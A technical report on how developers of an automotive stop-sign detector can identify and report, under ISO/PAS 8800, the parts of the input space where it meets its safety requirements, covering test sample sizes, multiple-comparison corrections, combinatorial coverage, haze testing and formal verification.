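# Reporting where in its input space an AI component meets its safety requirements

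## What ISO/PAS 8800 requires to be reported, and what an input space is

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. If AI behaves safely under some conditions but not others, the specification requires its developers to identify those conditions and report them to the engineers responsible for the larger system around the AI.

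A stop-sign detector is a program that marks any stop signs in pictures from a car's forward camera. Such a detector might find nearly all of them in clear air but miss too many in thick fog, even though every part of it works as built. The team that trained it may know this from its tests, but the engineers who decide when the car brakes, and whether it drives in fog at all, may not. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the detector's developers to report this limitation to those engineers.

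ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), costs 227 Swiss francs, and the free preview includes only the contents list and introduction. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), an openly published guide from BSI, the British national standards body, restates the requirements phase by phase and applies them to a stop-sign detector. Richard Hawkins, of the University of York, sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's work in this field, but his restatement may differ from the original in detail.

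### Broken parts and weak performance

Two older standards cover much of the safety of vehicle electronics. One of them, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, which means avoiding unreasonable risk when an electrical or electronic part malfunctions, for example because of a cracked sensor, a flipped bit in memory or a programming mistake. Engineers rate each hazard by severity (how badly it could injure someone), exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (how well a driver could avert the harm). They combine these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest), and label hazards that rate below A as QM, for quality management.

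ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction. These hazards come from functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in a system's specification or performance that lead to unsafe behaviour under some triggering condition. For the stop-sign detector in fog, the low detection rate is the insufficiency and the fog is the triggering condition. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers. Malfunctions, such as a dead camera, fall under ISO 26262.

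A hazard with a low rating under ISO 26262 may still need a SOTIF risk assessment. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), engineers at Qualcomm, studied a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways. AI-based perception helps decide whether the road is suitable, and a false positive can switch the feature on where the driver still needs to steer. They rated this hazard QM under ISO 26262 because the driver stays responsible for the car. Their SOTIF analysis found that the same hazard could cause severe injuries (class S2) and was only "normally controllable" (class C2), which was enough to require a separate assessment of the residual risk. They did not carry out that assessment, but assumed for the sake of discussion that the risk was too high. The case therefore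 illustrates how the two analyses can reach different conclusions, but doesn't measure how dangerous the feature is. Fog could lead to the same difference, because thick fog is rare on most roads and ISO 26262 rates a hazard of class S2 and C2 as QM when exposure is low or very low.

According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends ISO 26262 to deal with malfunctions of AI systems, and extends ISO 21448 to deal with their functional insufficiencies. It also covers some AI that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance.

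ISO/PAS 8800 defines an AI system as an "item or element that utilises one or more AI ...". Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, quote this definition and prefer it to the broader one in the European Union's AI Act because ISO defines an AI model as something that produces inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge", which includes every trained model and excludes programs that only follow fixed rules. An AI system consists of AI components. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, note that ISO counts pre-processing and post-processing steps as AI components, and that ISO 26262 still governs the steps that contain no AI. In everyday use, an AI component is only the part that contains the trained machine-learning model, such as an object detector.

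The encompassing system is the larger system that contains the AI system and allocates safety requirements to it. In Hawkins's example, it is an autonomous driving platform with several parallel channels of information. The camera is the primary channel for road signs. Its AI system cleans up each image, draws boxes around objects and labels each box. The results go into an object database, which combines them with data from the other channels and tracks each object's position. A decision component then uses the database to control the vehicle. The report about fog goes to the platform's designers because they know what the other channels could supply if the camera fell short, and the detector's team usually does not.

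A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO/PAS 8800 calls this an "assurance argument" and relies on it heavily. According to ISO, AI applications vary too widely and the state of the art moves too quickly for detailed requirements on process or product to be possible. So each project has to construct its own argument.

### The two cases to report

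An AI safety requirement is a testable condition on the AI system's behaviour, which developers derive from the safety requirements that the encompassing system's designers have allocated to it. As Hawkins restates the duty, developers must identify two cases and report them to the development process of the encompassing system:

- the AI system does not fully conform to its AI safety requirements;
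- the AI safety requirements are "only fulfilled for a limited part of the input space".

The accompanying objective is to specify the limitations of the AI system over its input space, so that developers can escalate them to the people building the encompassing system. The accompanying work product, which is the record this phase of development must produce, lists each known insufficiency of the AI system with the corresponding subdomains of the input space. A subdomain is a described part of that space, such as all scenes with heavy fog. An entry might record that the system detects stop signs less well than required in heavy fog. According to Hawkins, the designers of the encompassing system need this information to put mitigating measures in place.

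As restated, the duty requires developers to describe where in its input space the detector falls short, but not to quantify how much of that space is affected. For the platform's designers, this description is more useful than a statement that the detector works in 80% of its input space, because it identifies conditions, such as heavy fog, that they can keep the car out of. Other parts of the specification do cover quantitative measures, since its contents list includes subclauses on metrics and thresholds and on quantitative targets in assurance arguments.

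The work product is a list of failures. Hawkins's restatement has no name for the part of the input space where there is evidence that a stated requirement holds. This report calls it the "fulfilled region", which is not an ISO term. Subtracting the known insufficiencies from the whole input space would overstate this region, because the remainder includes conditions that nobody has tested, or has tested too little to conclude anything. Skoglund and colleagues' reasons for sending requirements back to the encompassing system's designers include this lack of evidence, which can prevent compliance from being shown even where the model may perform well. They also include the difficulty of finding suitable training and test data, and the possibility that the model generalises poorly to new conditions.

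Both cases presuppose that someone has already written requirements with thresholds. ISO leaves hazard analysis out of the document's scope and assigns it to vehicle-level safety engineering. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have broken the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle down into error rates for the AI component. The paper says this breakdown is not available for level 3 automation, where the car drives itself under limited conditions and a human takes over on request. Nolte and colleagues similarly object that the specification requires traceability from system-level safety to AI-specific safety but gives no specific method for it. If these objections are right, a report can be accurate about where a detector reaches its threshold and still leave open whether the threshold is safe.

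### A specification under revision

The wording of the reporting requirement may change. ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, a class of ISO document below a full International Standard, and ISO has listed it as "to be revised" since 10 February 2026. The first plan was to divide its successor into parts, each also a Publicly Available Specification. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* was to contain the general requirements, but ISO abandoned that proposal on 16 March 2026. ISO also dropped the proposed Part 1.

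On 3 March, before dropping the old Part 2, ISO received a proposal for a replacement, and on 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the vocabulary and concepts for the series. The new Part 2 will set out general requirements that do not depend on any particular AI technology, and later parts will refine them for specific methods such as machine learning. According to DIN, the German standards institute, work on two companion DIN documents, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began on 2 June 2026. The scope statements of the new ISO parts do not mention input spaces or the reporting of limits, and registration is an early step in ISO's process, so for now developers have to work with the 2024 text.

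### Semantic and syntactic input space

The input space is the set of inputs the developers intend the AI system to handle. Hawkins defines it in two ways at once.

The semantic input space describes inputs by the real-world conditions behind them, such as rain, fog, lighting, and the types of road and sign. Hawkins describes this space using an operational design domain (ODD), a statement of the conditions under which designers intend a system to operate. He follows the ODD structure in ISO 34503, which groups conditions into scenery, environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as other traffic. People can read and challenge an ODD without understanding pixel data.

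The syntactic input space describes the same inputs as data, in terms of image size, resolution and other properties of the signal. Most of these properties follow from design decisions outside the AI system, above all the choice of camera. In Hawkins's example, a pre-processing step normalises light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes images, and it may reject an image that is too dark, too noisy or spoiled by dead pixels. The trained model never receives a rejected image, but the AI system does, so the rejection has to be handled. Hawkins suggests that it could trigger a safe-state mechanism in the encompassing system. A nearly black frame can therefore belong to the input space of the AI system but not to that of the model.

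Both definitions start out coarse, and developers refine them as they work. At first, they don't know which features of a road scene will affect the detector. Tests may show that the angle of glare matters a great deal and the colour of the car ahead hardly at all, so developers add glare angle to the semantic definition. The syntactic definition gains detail as engineers choose sensors. The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 includes a subclause on this refinement. The quality of the report depends on it, because developers can tie an insufficiency only to a subdomain that the definition can express. If the ODD says only "fog", a team that has found problems only in dense fog can't limit the reported insufficiency to dense fog.

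Nolte and colleagues caution against treating any of this as specific to AI. An automated vehicle with purely rule-based software would also need a careful account of the world it drives in. But they do regard the next step, arguing that a dataset covers the input space well enough, as specific to AI.

That argument has to account for a many-to-one relation between the two descriptions. If X is the set of possible images and S is the set of semantic descriptions, each image in X has one description in S, and very many images share the same description. For example, "heavy fog, no rain, normal daylight, no glare, sign undamaged and in full view" applies whether the sign is 10 metres away or 75, on the left of the picture or the right, in front of a hedge or a white van. Each of these scenes produces a different array of pixel values, and even a small colour image has more possible arrays than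 any test could cover.

A boundary drawn in S, such as "no more than medium fog", therefore never fixes a boundary in X. An engineer can learn from it which weather to avoid, but not how to tell from the pixels which side an image falls on, and it sets no limits on resolution, noise or compression. A test on a few hundred images with the same description can support a claim about average performance under that description, but the detector may still fail on individual images. Changing the camera alters the images but not their semantic descriptions, so a boundary established by tests with the old camera need not hold for the new one. In Hawkins's project, the data were collected with a different camera from the one on the target vehicle. He accepts the data on the ground that the two cameras have comparable performance and identical resolution.

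An image does not always determine its description either, since a washed-out picture may come from thin fog or from a smeared lens. A car on the road receives images without descriptions, so if the platform is to treat heavy fog differently, some device has to estimate the fog from the image or from another sensor. Engineers call such a device a run-time monitor when its task is to judge, during operation, whether an input or output can be trusted.

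### The stop-sign detector in full

Hawkins begins with the whole vehicle. Safety analysis fixes how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, a figure he does not print. Dividing it by the number of signs a car is likely to encounter over that distance gives the permissible probability of missing any single sign. With invented figures, a budget of 0.01 misses per 1,000 miles and 200 signs along the way would allow one miss in 20,000 signs. The camera, however, delivers a stream of frames, so the detector has many chances at each sign and the decision component can wait for several detections to agree. The system architect works out how many frames must contain a detection, and the car's top speed and worst-case braking determine how far away the sign may still be when detection starts. Three safety requirements (SR) result, and Hawkins turns them into two machine-learning requirements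 (MLR) that a data scientist can test:

- **SR1, missed signs.** While a stop sign on the planned path is within 80 metres, the component must detect it in its correct location in 95% of frames.
- **SR2, false signs.** Where the planned path has no stop sign, the component must report none in more than 99% of frames. (Hawkins's sentence permits another reading; this is the likelier one.)
- **SR3, position.** A detected sign must lie within 1.2 metres of its true position.
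- **MLR1, performance.** Mean average precision in detecting a stop sign must be at least 0.90.
- **MLR2, robustness.** The detector must satisfy MLR1 across stated ranges of six environmental features.

At an assumed 30 frames a second and 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers the last 80 metres in just under six seconds and records about 173 frames. SR1 allows a miss in about nine of them. SR2 allows 18 false detections a minute on a road without stop signs. Scattered errors do little harm if the decision component waits for agreement between frames. Consecutive errors can do more harm, and fog is likely to cause them because it persists from one frame to the next. A per-frame error rate does not distinguish scattered errors from consecutive ones.

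MLR1 uses mean average precision, which is calculated from precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union, which is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For example, two boxes of 40 by 40 pixels, one shifted sideways by 10 pixels, share 1,200 of the 2,000 pixels they cover and score 0.6. Each report also has a confidence score. As engineers lower the score at which a report counts, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the precision averaged over the levels of recall, and mean average precision averages this again over object classes or several overlap thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1, but a score of 0.90 does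 not mean that the detector finds 90% of signs. The same detector will also score differently under a stricter overlap threshold, and MLR1 as printed does not specify the threshold.

Hawkins chooses the measure because it combines all three safety requirements, but he acknowledges that someone must justify that 0.90 is enough to satisfy SR1, SR2 and SR3. The position requirement, SR3, is the hardest to justify this way. If the detector draws a box 10% too wide and 10% too tall around a sign 80 metres away, the overlap is still 0.83, which most benchmarks would accept. But if a later stage infers distance from apparent size, it will place the sign at about 73 metres, an error roughly six times what SR3 permits. Hawkins therefore asks for distances calculated from the video images to support the threshold.

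MLR2 is where the input space enters. Hawkins calls his list of features simplified, and it has six entries:

| Feature | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage | none, minor, severe | 3 |

Taking one value from each row gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Each combination is a cell, the smallest subdomain that testing can address with this table. The subdomain "high fog" contains 432 cells, a quarter of the total. The share of driving that takes place in high fog may be different, because it depends on the operational profile, the probability with which each kind of input occurs in use. The table contains no probabilities. It also does not define "low", "medium" and "high"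 by visibility in metres, so the reader cannot tell which of the four fog values corresponds to the limit Hawkins reports. That limit is a haze level of 0.5 on an image-processing scale, up to which the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90.

The number of cells is already large for the amount of data. Hawkins wants samples for every viable combination, which rules out some of the 1,728, and equal numbers for every type of sign. His dataset has approximately 52,000 images in 43 classes. Divided evenly, that would be about 1,200 images of stop signs, fewer than one per cell, and he reserves a fifth of each class for internal testing. His analysis finds too few samples with heavy rain, and he fills such gaps with synthetic images, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog. Any evidence in the more extreme cells is therefore likely to consist mostly of synthetic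 images, and some of those cells may have no evidence.

The pictures also come from German roads, while the car is to drive on British ones, and Hawkins has the irrelevant German signs removed. The word "domain" could therefore refer to the places where the car will drive, the places where the data came from, or the altered images in the verification set. ISO's work proposal for a common vocabulary, *Terminology and concepts for domain engineering of AI systems*, lists "operational domain", "data domain", "validation domain" and "operating conditions" among the terms already in use, and warns of confusion. A report that a requirement holds "in the domain" is of little use unless its writers specify which domain they mean.

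Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector scores 0.95 in clear air and 0.70 in high fog. MLR1 specifies no conditions, and the detector satisfies it over a limited part of the input space. MLR2 requires 0.90 over the whole table, including high fog, so the detector fails to conform to it. The wording of the requirement therefore determines which of the two reportable cases the fog result falls under. This does no harm, because both reports go to the same people.

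A third, more troublesome possibility is that the detector's team removes high fog from the definition of the input space. The detector would then satisfy MLR1 and MLR2 everywhere in the remaining space, leaving nothing to report. Hawkins allows for such a change, but as a renegotiation with the system safety process. His example is a platform that has to operate only up to a certain level of fog. If the detector's team made the change alone, the car could still drive into high fog, and the platform's designers would have no reason to expect trouble there.

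## Finding the part of the input space where a requirement is met

To map where in the input space the stop-sign detector meets its requirements, the team chooses features that describe the space and uses them to divide it into cells. It gathers test data that was not used in training, decides what counts as a pass and runs the tests. Then it looks for failures that the features do not explain and redraws the boundaries. ISO/PAS 8800, as Hawkins restates it, requires test cases that "adequately verify" the safety requirements within the specified input space, but the restatement does not specify how many tests are adequate.

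### Features, cells and pass criteria

Hawkins picks his six features by examining the operating environment and considering where machine learning tends to be fragile. He suggests measuring the effect of a candidate feature in simulation, on altered images or in the laboratory.

Many features, such as fog density, vary continuously. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out that testers must divide such features into a finite set of values before they can count combinations. Poorly placed cuts can hide differences in performance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector misses 1% of signs when visibility is above 150 metres and 20% when it is below. In a cell covering visibility from 100 to 200 metres, with images spread evenly over the range, the miss rate would be about 10%, far from the rate in either half.

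ISO/PAS 8800 refers developers to methods from ISO 26262 for deriving test cases, including equivalence classes and boundary values. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), a technical specification on software testing, names the same two techniques. In conventional software, an equivalence class is a set of inputs that the program should handle the same way, so one test can stand for the whole class. A cell of road scenes needs a sample of images instead, because the detector may find the sign in one foggy image and miss it in the next. Boundary values are easier to apply to road scenes, and the team that built Hawkins's verification set added images at the extremes of each range.

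Each test case also needs a pass/fail criterion. Two of Hawkins's safety requirements supply one directly because each frame either passes or fails. SR1 allows failures in at most 5% of frames with a stop sign, and SR2 allows them in fewer than 1% of frames without one. MLR1 is harder to use because mean average precision is a score for a set of images, so no single image can pass or fail it. A team can calculate the score for each cell, but each score then needs a margin of error, which will be wide if the cell has only a handful of images.

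### How many tests a cell needs

Suppose the detector's true failure rate in a cell is *p*. The probability that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is the highest rate the requirement allows, the team wants this probability to be small, at most some value α, because otherwise a cell at the limit could easily pass by luck. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = α and solving for *n* gives

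*n* = ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up to a whole number. For a failure rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence, *p* and α are both 0.05 and the formula gives 58.4, so the cell needs 59 tests without a failure. For a failure rate of at most 1%, it needs 299.

"95% confidence" describes the test procedure, and means that a cell whose true failure rate is 5% or more will pass at most 5% of the time. The probability that a passing cell is good also depends on how many cells were bad to begin with, so it may not be 95%.

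Allowing no failures keeps the number of tests low but rejects many good cells. A detector that misses 1% of signs in a cell, a fifth of the rate SR1 allows, has a 45% chance of at least one miss in 59 tests. The team can instead decide in advance to allow some failures and run more tests. Demonstrating the same 5% limit at the same confidence takes 93 tests with one allowed failure and 124 with two.

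Running 59 tests in each of the 1,728 cells takes 101,952 tests. If half of the cells turned out to be impossible combinations, the total would still be about 51,000. SR2 has a stricter limit, so each cell needs 299 tests, but it has fewer cells because obscuration and damage describe a sign and do not apply where there is none. Rain, fog, glare and ambient light give 192 cells, which need 57,408 images in total.

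### False passes across many cells

When each cell has a 5% chance of wrongly passing and there are hundreds of cells, some will almost certainly pass wrongly. For example, the detector might miss 6% of signs in each of the 432 high-fog cells, slightly more than SR1 allows. Each cell would then have a 2.6% chance of 59 passes in a row, so about 11 of the 432 would pass. If the team draws the fulfilled region around every cell that passed, the region will include those 11. In the worst case, with a failure rate of exactly 5% everywhere, about 84 of the 1,728 cells would pass by luck.

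The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of cells. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so if each of 1,728 cells has at most a 0.05/1,728 chance of a false pass, the chance of any false pass on the whole map is at most 5%. Using 0.05/1,728 instead of 0.05 in the formula raises the number of tests needed per cell from 59 to 204.

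| Highest allowed failure rate | Tests per cell | Total for 1,728 cells | Tests per cell, corrected | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 101,952 | 204 | 352,512 |
| 1% | 299 | 516,672 | 1,040 | 1,797,120 |

The correction causes even more good cells to be rejected. A detector that misses 1% of signs has only a 13% chance of passing 204 tests without a failure. To avoid losing most of its good cells, a team would have to allow failures and run even more tests, or accept a small number of false passes and tell the platform's designers roughly how many to expect. The right choice depends on what the car does in a wrongly passed cell. In either case, the team can't report 1,728 separate results at 95% confidence as though the whole map had that confidence.

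### Independent tests, and the data Hawkins has

The formula assumes independent tests, an assumption that is easy to violate with video. At 30 frames a second, a car records 59 frames in about two seconds, so a team could collect its whole quota for a cell from one approach to one sign. It would then learn only whether the detector can find that sign.

Dividing the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ gives a rough estimate of how many independent frames the sample is worth, where *m* is the number of frames per sign and ρ is the correlation between the results on two frames of the same sign. With 30 frames per sign and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, so 60 frames from two signs carry about as much information as four independent frames. It is safer to take one randomly chosen frame from each of 59 different signs. Even those frames may not be independent if they were taken on the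 same foggy morning, on the same stretch of road or with the same camera.

Test data must also be independent of the training data. ISO/IEC defines test data as disjoint from the data used for training and for comparing candidate models, and the University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, a guidance page on machine-learning safety, requires the same separation. Even when the files are separate, information leaks between the sets if neighbouring frames of one video end up in both. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) measured the effect by adding leakage to a clean split in steps. The first two steps, to 10% and then 20% leakage, each raised mean average precision by more than 12%, while later steps added no more than 5%. A rise of 12% would lift a detector from 0.80 to roughly the 0.90 that MLR1 requires.

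Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, took care to prevent this when they built the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of sign images. They filmed about ten hours of driving and assigned all the images of each physical sign to the same subset, explaining that the subsets would otherwise not be statistically independent. They kept only 30 images of each sign because a slow car films many near-identical frames, so signs found in slow traffic, such as stop signs, would have been over-represented.

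Hawkins's data fall far short of the totals in the table. He has roughly 52,000 images for 1,728 cells, an average of about 30 per cell across all 43 classes of sign. The 20% that he holds back for internal testing average about six per cell. Ordinary conditions will have many more images than extreme ones, and removing impossible combinations would raise the average for the remaining cells. He does not say whether he keeps the frames of one sign together when he splits the data.

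The number of different signs may be a tighter limit than the number of images. Hawkins does not name his dataset, but it resembles the benchmark of Stallkamp and colleagues in size, country and number of classes. That benchmark has 51,840 images of German signs in 43 classes. At 30 images per sign, it covers 1,728 physical signs, which happens to equal the number of cells. The average class has about 40 signs, fewer than the 59 that a single cell requires. All the filming was done in daytime, so images for the "dark" cells would have to come from elsewhere. The match is uncertain because the benchmark consists of cropped pictures with one sign each, which suit naming signs better than finding them in a road scene. If Hawkins did use it, synthetic weather would let him place the same signs in many cells, but every cell would then depend on the same few dozen stop signs.

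People outside the development team create a separate verification dataset for the final judgement. It includes additional images at the extremes of the features, and images of combinations that experts consider hard for human drivers or earlier automated vehicles, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. Hawkins does not state the dataset's size, so readers cannot tell from his guide how many tests any cell received.

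### Locating the boundary in haze

A team can vary one feature gradually to find the point where performance becomes too low, instead of filling every cell. Hawkins does this for fog, which he expects to be particularly difficult for the detector's camera, and arrives at the haze limit of 0.5.

He uses DeepCert, a tool that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, built to test image classifiers, programs that assign one label to a whole picture. The tool creates haze by blending each pixel with a single haze colour:

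new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour.

At haze level ε = 0 the image is unchanged, at ε = 0.5 every pixel is halfway to the haze colour, and at ε = 1 every pixel is the haze colour. For each image, the tool first checks that the classifier labels the clear version correctly. It then tries ε = 0.5. If the label is still right, it tries 0.75, and if not, 0.25. Each test halves the interval that contains the failure point. In a study of German speed-limit signs, Paterson and colleagues stopped when the interval was narrower than 0.002, which takes nine halvings. Repeating the search for all the test images gives the share that the classifier still labels correctly at each haze level, so an engineer can find the level at which this share drops below the required value.

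A detector's mean average precision has no such failure point for a single image. The natural adaptation is to apply one level of haze to the whole test set, calculate the score, and repeat at other levels. Hawkins does not explain how he adapted the tool. He calls his selected model "Model 3b", a label Paterson and colleagues also use for one of their classifiers, and doesn't say whether the two are related.

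The speed-limit study shows why a team should find where each model meets the requirement before choosing one. In clear images, the most accurate of six classifiers labelled 98.8% correctly and the runner-up 98.4%. The runner-up was more accurate above a haze level of about 0.7 and when Paterson and colleagues increased the contrast. Another model performed relatively well in haze but poorly with increased contrast. A model can therefore have a larger fulfilled region than another in fog but a smaller one in harsh light.

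Their results also show that a consistently high score can be misleading. Haze barely reduced accuracy for one speed limit sign. Both of the best classifiers gave that label to a plain block of haze colour, so at ε = 1 they were "correct" about pictures that contained no sign. A team that saw only the score would have concluded that the models recognised this sign in any fog.

Hawkins's limit of 0.5 comes from varying haze alone, so the detector may fail at 0.3 when the scene is also dark or the sign is partly hidden. His verification set contains such combinations, but he reports a curve only for haze. The score is an average over many images, and he gives no confidence interval for the point where it crosses 0.9. He also writes that verification must show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but he reports no measurement of human drivers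 in fog.

The haze is also synthetic and lies evenly over the picture, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that realistic haze requires more complex models. Hawkins doesn't convert haze level to metres of visibility, and no single conversion exists because it depends on the distance to the sign. In the standard physical model of uniform fog, the haze level at distance *d* is ε = 1 − e^(−β*d*), where β is the density of the fog, and visibility is about 3/β. A haze level of 0.5 then corresponds to a visibility about 4.3 times the distance to the sign, which is roughly 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away and less than 90 metres for one 20 metres away. The platform's designers would need to know which visibility Hawkins's test represents before they could set a limit that a visibility sensor can enforce.

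### Covering combinations

Combinatorial testing addresses the weakness of testing one feature at a time, without requiring a test in every cell. Testers choose a strength *t*, and every combination of values of any *t* features must appear in at least one test. Testing with *t* = 2 is called pairwise testing. Hawkins's six features have 183 pairs of values, such as "high fog and dark" or "low rain and minor damage". Each image contains 15 pairs, one for every two features, so a small, well-chosen set of images can cover them all. The minimum is 16 images, because rain and fog alone form 16 pairs, and standard designs need no more than 25. For *t* = 3, there are 847 combinations and the minimum is 64 images.

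The argument for stopping at small values of *t* comes from conventional software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of failures. It also warns that a fault may appear only when more than *t* inputs are combined, and recommends adding other methods such as random tests.

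A second problem is that testing a combination of input values once may not reveal a trained detector's failures. A conventional program that mishandles a pair of values will often do so every time, so one test can reveal the fault. But a detector that misses the sign in 10% of dark, foggy images will usually pass a test on a single such image. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid combinations that appear in a dataset, and notes that other researchers have criticised its use in deep learning. By this definition, full coverage means only that the data contain every combination, not that the detector met its requirement for each one.

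Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, tested a model that marks the track pixels in images from trains and trams. Their test images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but the weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with none for fog. When they added synthetic fog to the test images, the model's score, the average overlap between the predicted and true areas, fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. They also point out that one image is enough to count a combination as covered.

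Coverage is still useful for finding gaps before testing begins. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes a variant that looks for combinations present in one dataset but absent from another. The stop-sign team could use it to find conditions that occur on British roads but are missing from the German images.

A team can also combine pairwise testing with the sample-size formula. If it wants 59 tests for each of the 183 pairs, it needs at least 944 images, because each of the 16 pairs of rain and fog needs its own 59. A Bonferroni correction for 183 pairs raises the 59 to 160 and the minimum to 2,560 images. That is less than 1% of the 352,512 tests for separate cells, but the results only support a claim about the average across each pair's cells and can't rule out a bad cell among them. For example, the pair "high fog and dark" contains 144 cells. If the detector missed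 every sign in one of those cells and none in the others, its miss rate for the pair would be 0.7%, assuming equal numbers of images per cell, and the pair would probably pass.

### Proving robustness around one image

Tests sample the input space, while formal verification uses mathematics to check whether a property holds for every input in a defined set. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) describes how to apply formal verification to neural networks. An engineer describes the network and the required property in mathematical form, and a solver or similar tool returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

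The property is usually local, meaning it concerns variations of one image. In the standard's example, the network must still label an image of a car "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. The proof does not extend to any other image in the dataset. A global property would hold for all possible inputs. ISO/IEC considers this more practical where each input has its own meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, where an engineer can state the valid range of a speed or a heading. A single pixel has no such meaning, so the set of all valid images of stop signs in fog is hard to define.

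Paterson and colleagues used Marabou, a formal verification tool for neural networks, to check the effect of haze. For one image, they gave it the network's equations, the haze formula with the haze level ε anywhere between 0 and a limit, and the condition that some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. If no value of ε satisfies all three, the network labels the image correctly at every haze level up to the limit.

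Verification and testing found the same failure points for 30 images of speed-limit signs, but not for an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Testing had put that image's failure point at a haze level of 0.365, but the solver found a wrong label at 0.0723. The network was wrong from there to at least 0.15, right again by 0.18, and wrong again at 0.365. A search that halves an interval relies on the network staying wrong once it has gone wrong, which wasn't the case here. Hawkins's haze limit could have the same problem if he tested only a few levels, although an average over many images is likely to vary more smoothly than the result for one.

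Verification also shows that a classifier's robustness depends on the kind of change made to the image. Engineers often verify robustness against tiny arbitrary changes to every pixel. By that measure, two of the speed-limit classifiers were equally robust on one image, but one tolerated twice as much haze as the other (0.451 against 0.225).

The main obstacle to formal verification is the size of the network. Paterson and colleagues verified their two smallest traffic-sign models, which had accuracies of 81.6% and 84.7%, but did not report proofs for the larger ones that reached 98%. According to Sahu and Carlan, formal methods are feasible for networks with a few thousand neurons, whereas safety-critical functions usually need millions of neurons and parameters. Hawkins's detector belongs to YOLO, a family of large object detectors. He describes DeepCert as a source of both test and formal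 evidence, but does not say which properties, if any, he proved for the detector, or on which images. Even a successful proof would cover only one image under one formula for haze. For the fulfilled region, such a proof is mainly useful for checking whether ordinary tests missed failures between the haze levels tested.

### Testing in order to find defects

A random sample from a cell contains mostly ordinary images, and rare failures may not appear in it. Defect-based testing deliberately looks for images that are likely to cause trouble. Sahu and Carlan adapt the idea from conventional software, where a tester might enter a zero to provoke a division error. Their procedure has four steps:

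1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as coverage of the operating conditions, and identify the kind of defect it can reveal.
2. Apply the measure to the test data and, if the data fall short of the target, add new images.
3. Run the component on the new images. If its score drops, the images have revealed a weakness and are worth keeping.
4. Repeat with another measure to look for a different kind of defect.

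They tried this on a stop-sign recogniser with the German benchmark. It missed 3.33% of stop signs in the original images. The test data had no snow, so they added it synthetically, and the miss rate rose to 32.6%. Hawkins's table has no entry for snow either, so a detector could pass in all 1,728 of its cells and still miss a third of the signs on a snowy road.

Sahu and Carlan also altered images of other objects with noise designed to make the recogniser detect a stop sign, which worked in 25.82% of cases. In a third trial, they generated images to trigger patterns of activity inside the network that the test data had never triggered. The recogniser then missed 98.33% of stop signs. The snow result is the most relevant to a fulfilled region, because snow falls on real roads. Sahu and Carlan advise developers to check whether artificially created defects could occur in the operational design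 domain. They leave open whether synthetic test data can replace collected data.

One genuine failure is enough to show that the detector can fail in a given condition. But a test set chosen for its difficulty is a poor guide to how often failures occur, because its failure rate depends on how hard the testers tried to find failures. For the same reason, such tests should not count towards the 59, which must be randomly sampled. Finding no failures is also weak evidence because, as Sahu and Carlan acknowledge, their procedure is only as good as the measures developers put into it.

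### Failures that the features do not explain

After the planned tests, some cells will contain both passes and failures with no obvious pattern. For instance, the detector may miss signs in front of red shopfronts, but the table doesn't describe the background. Researchers call a group of inputs with unusually high error an error slice, and have developed methods to find such groups automatically.

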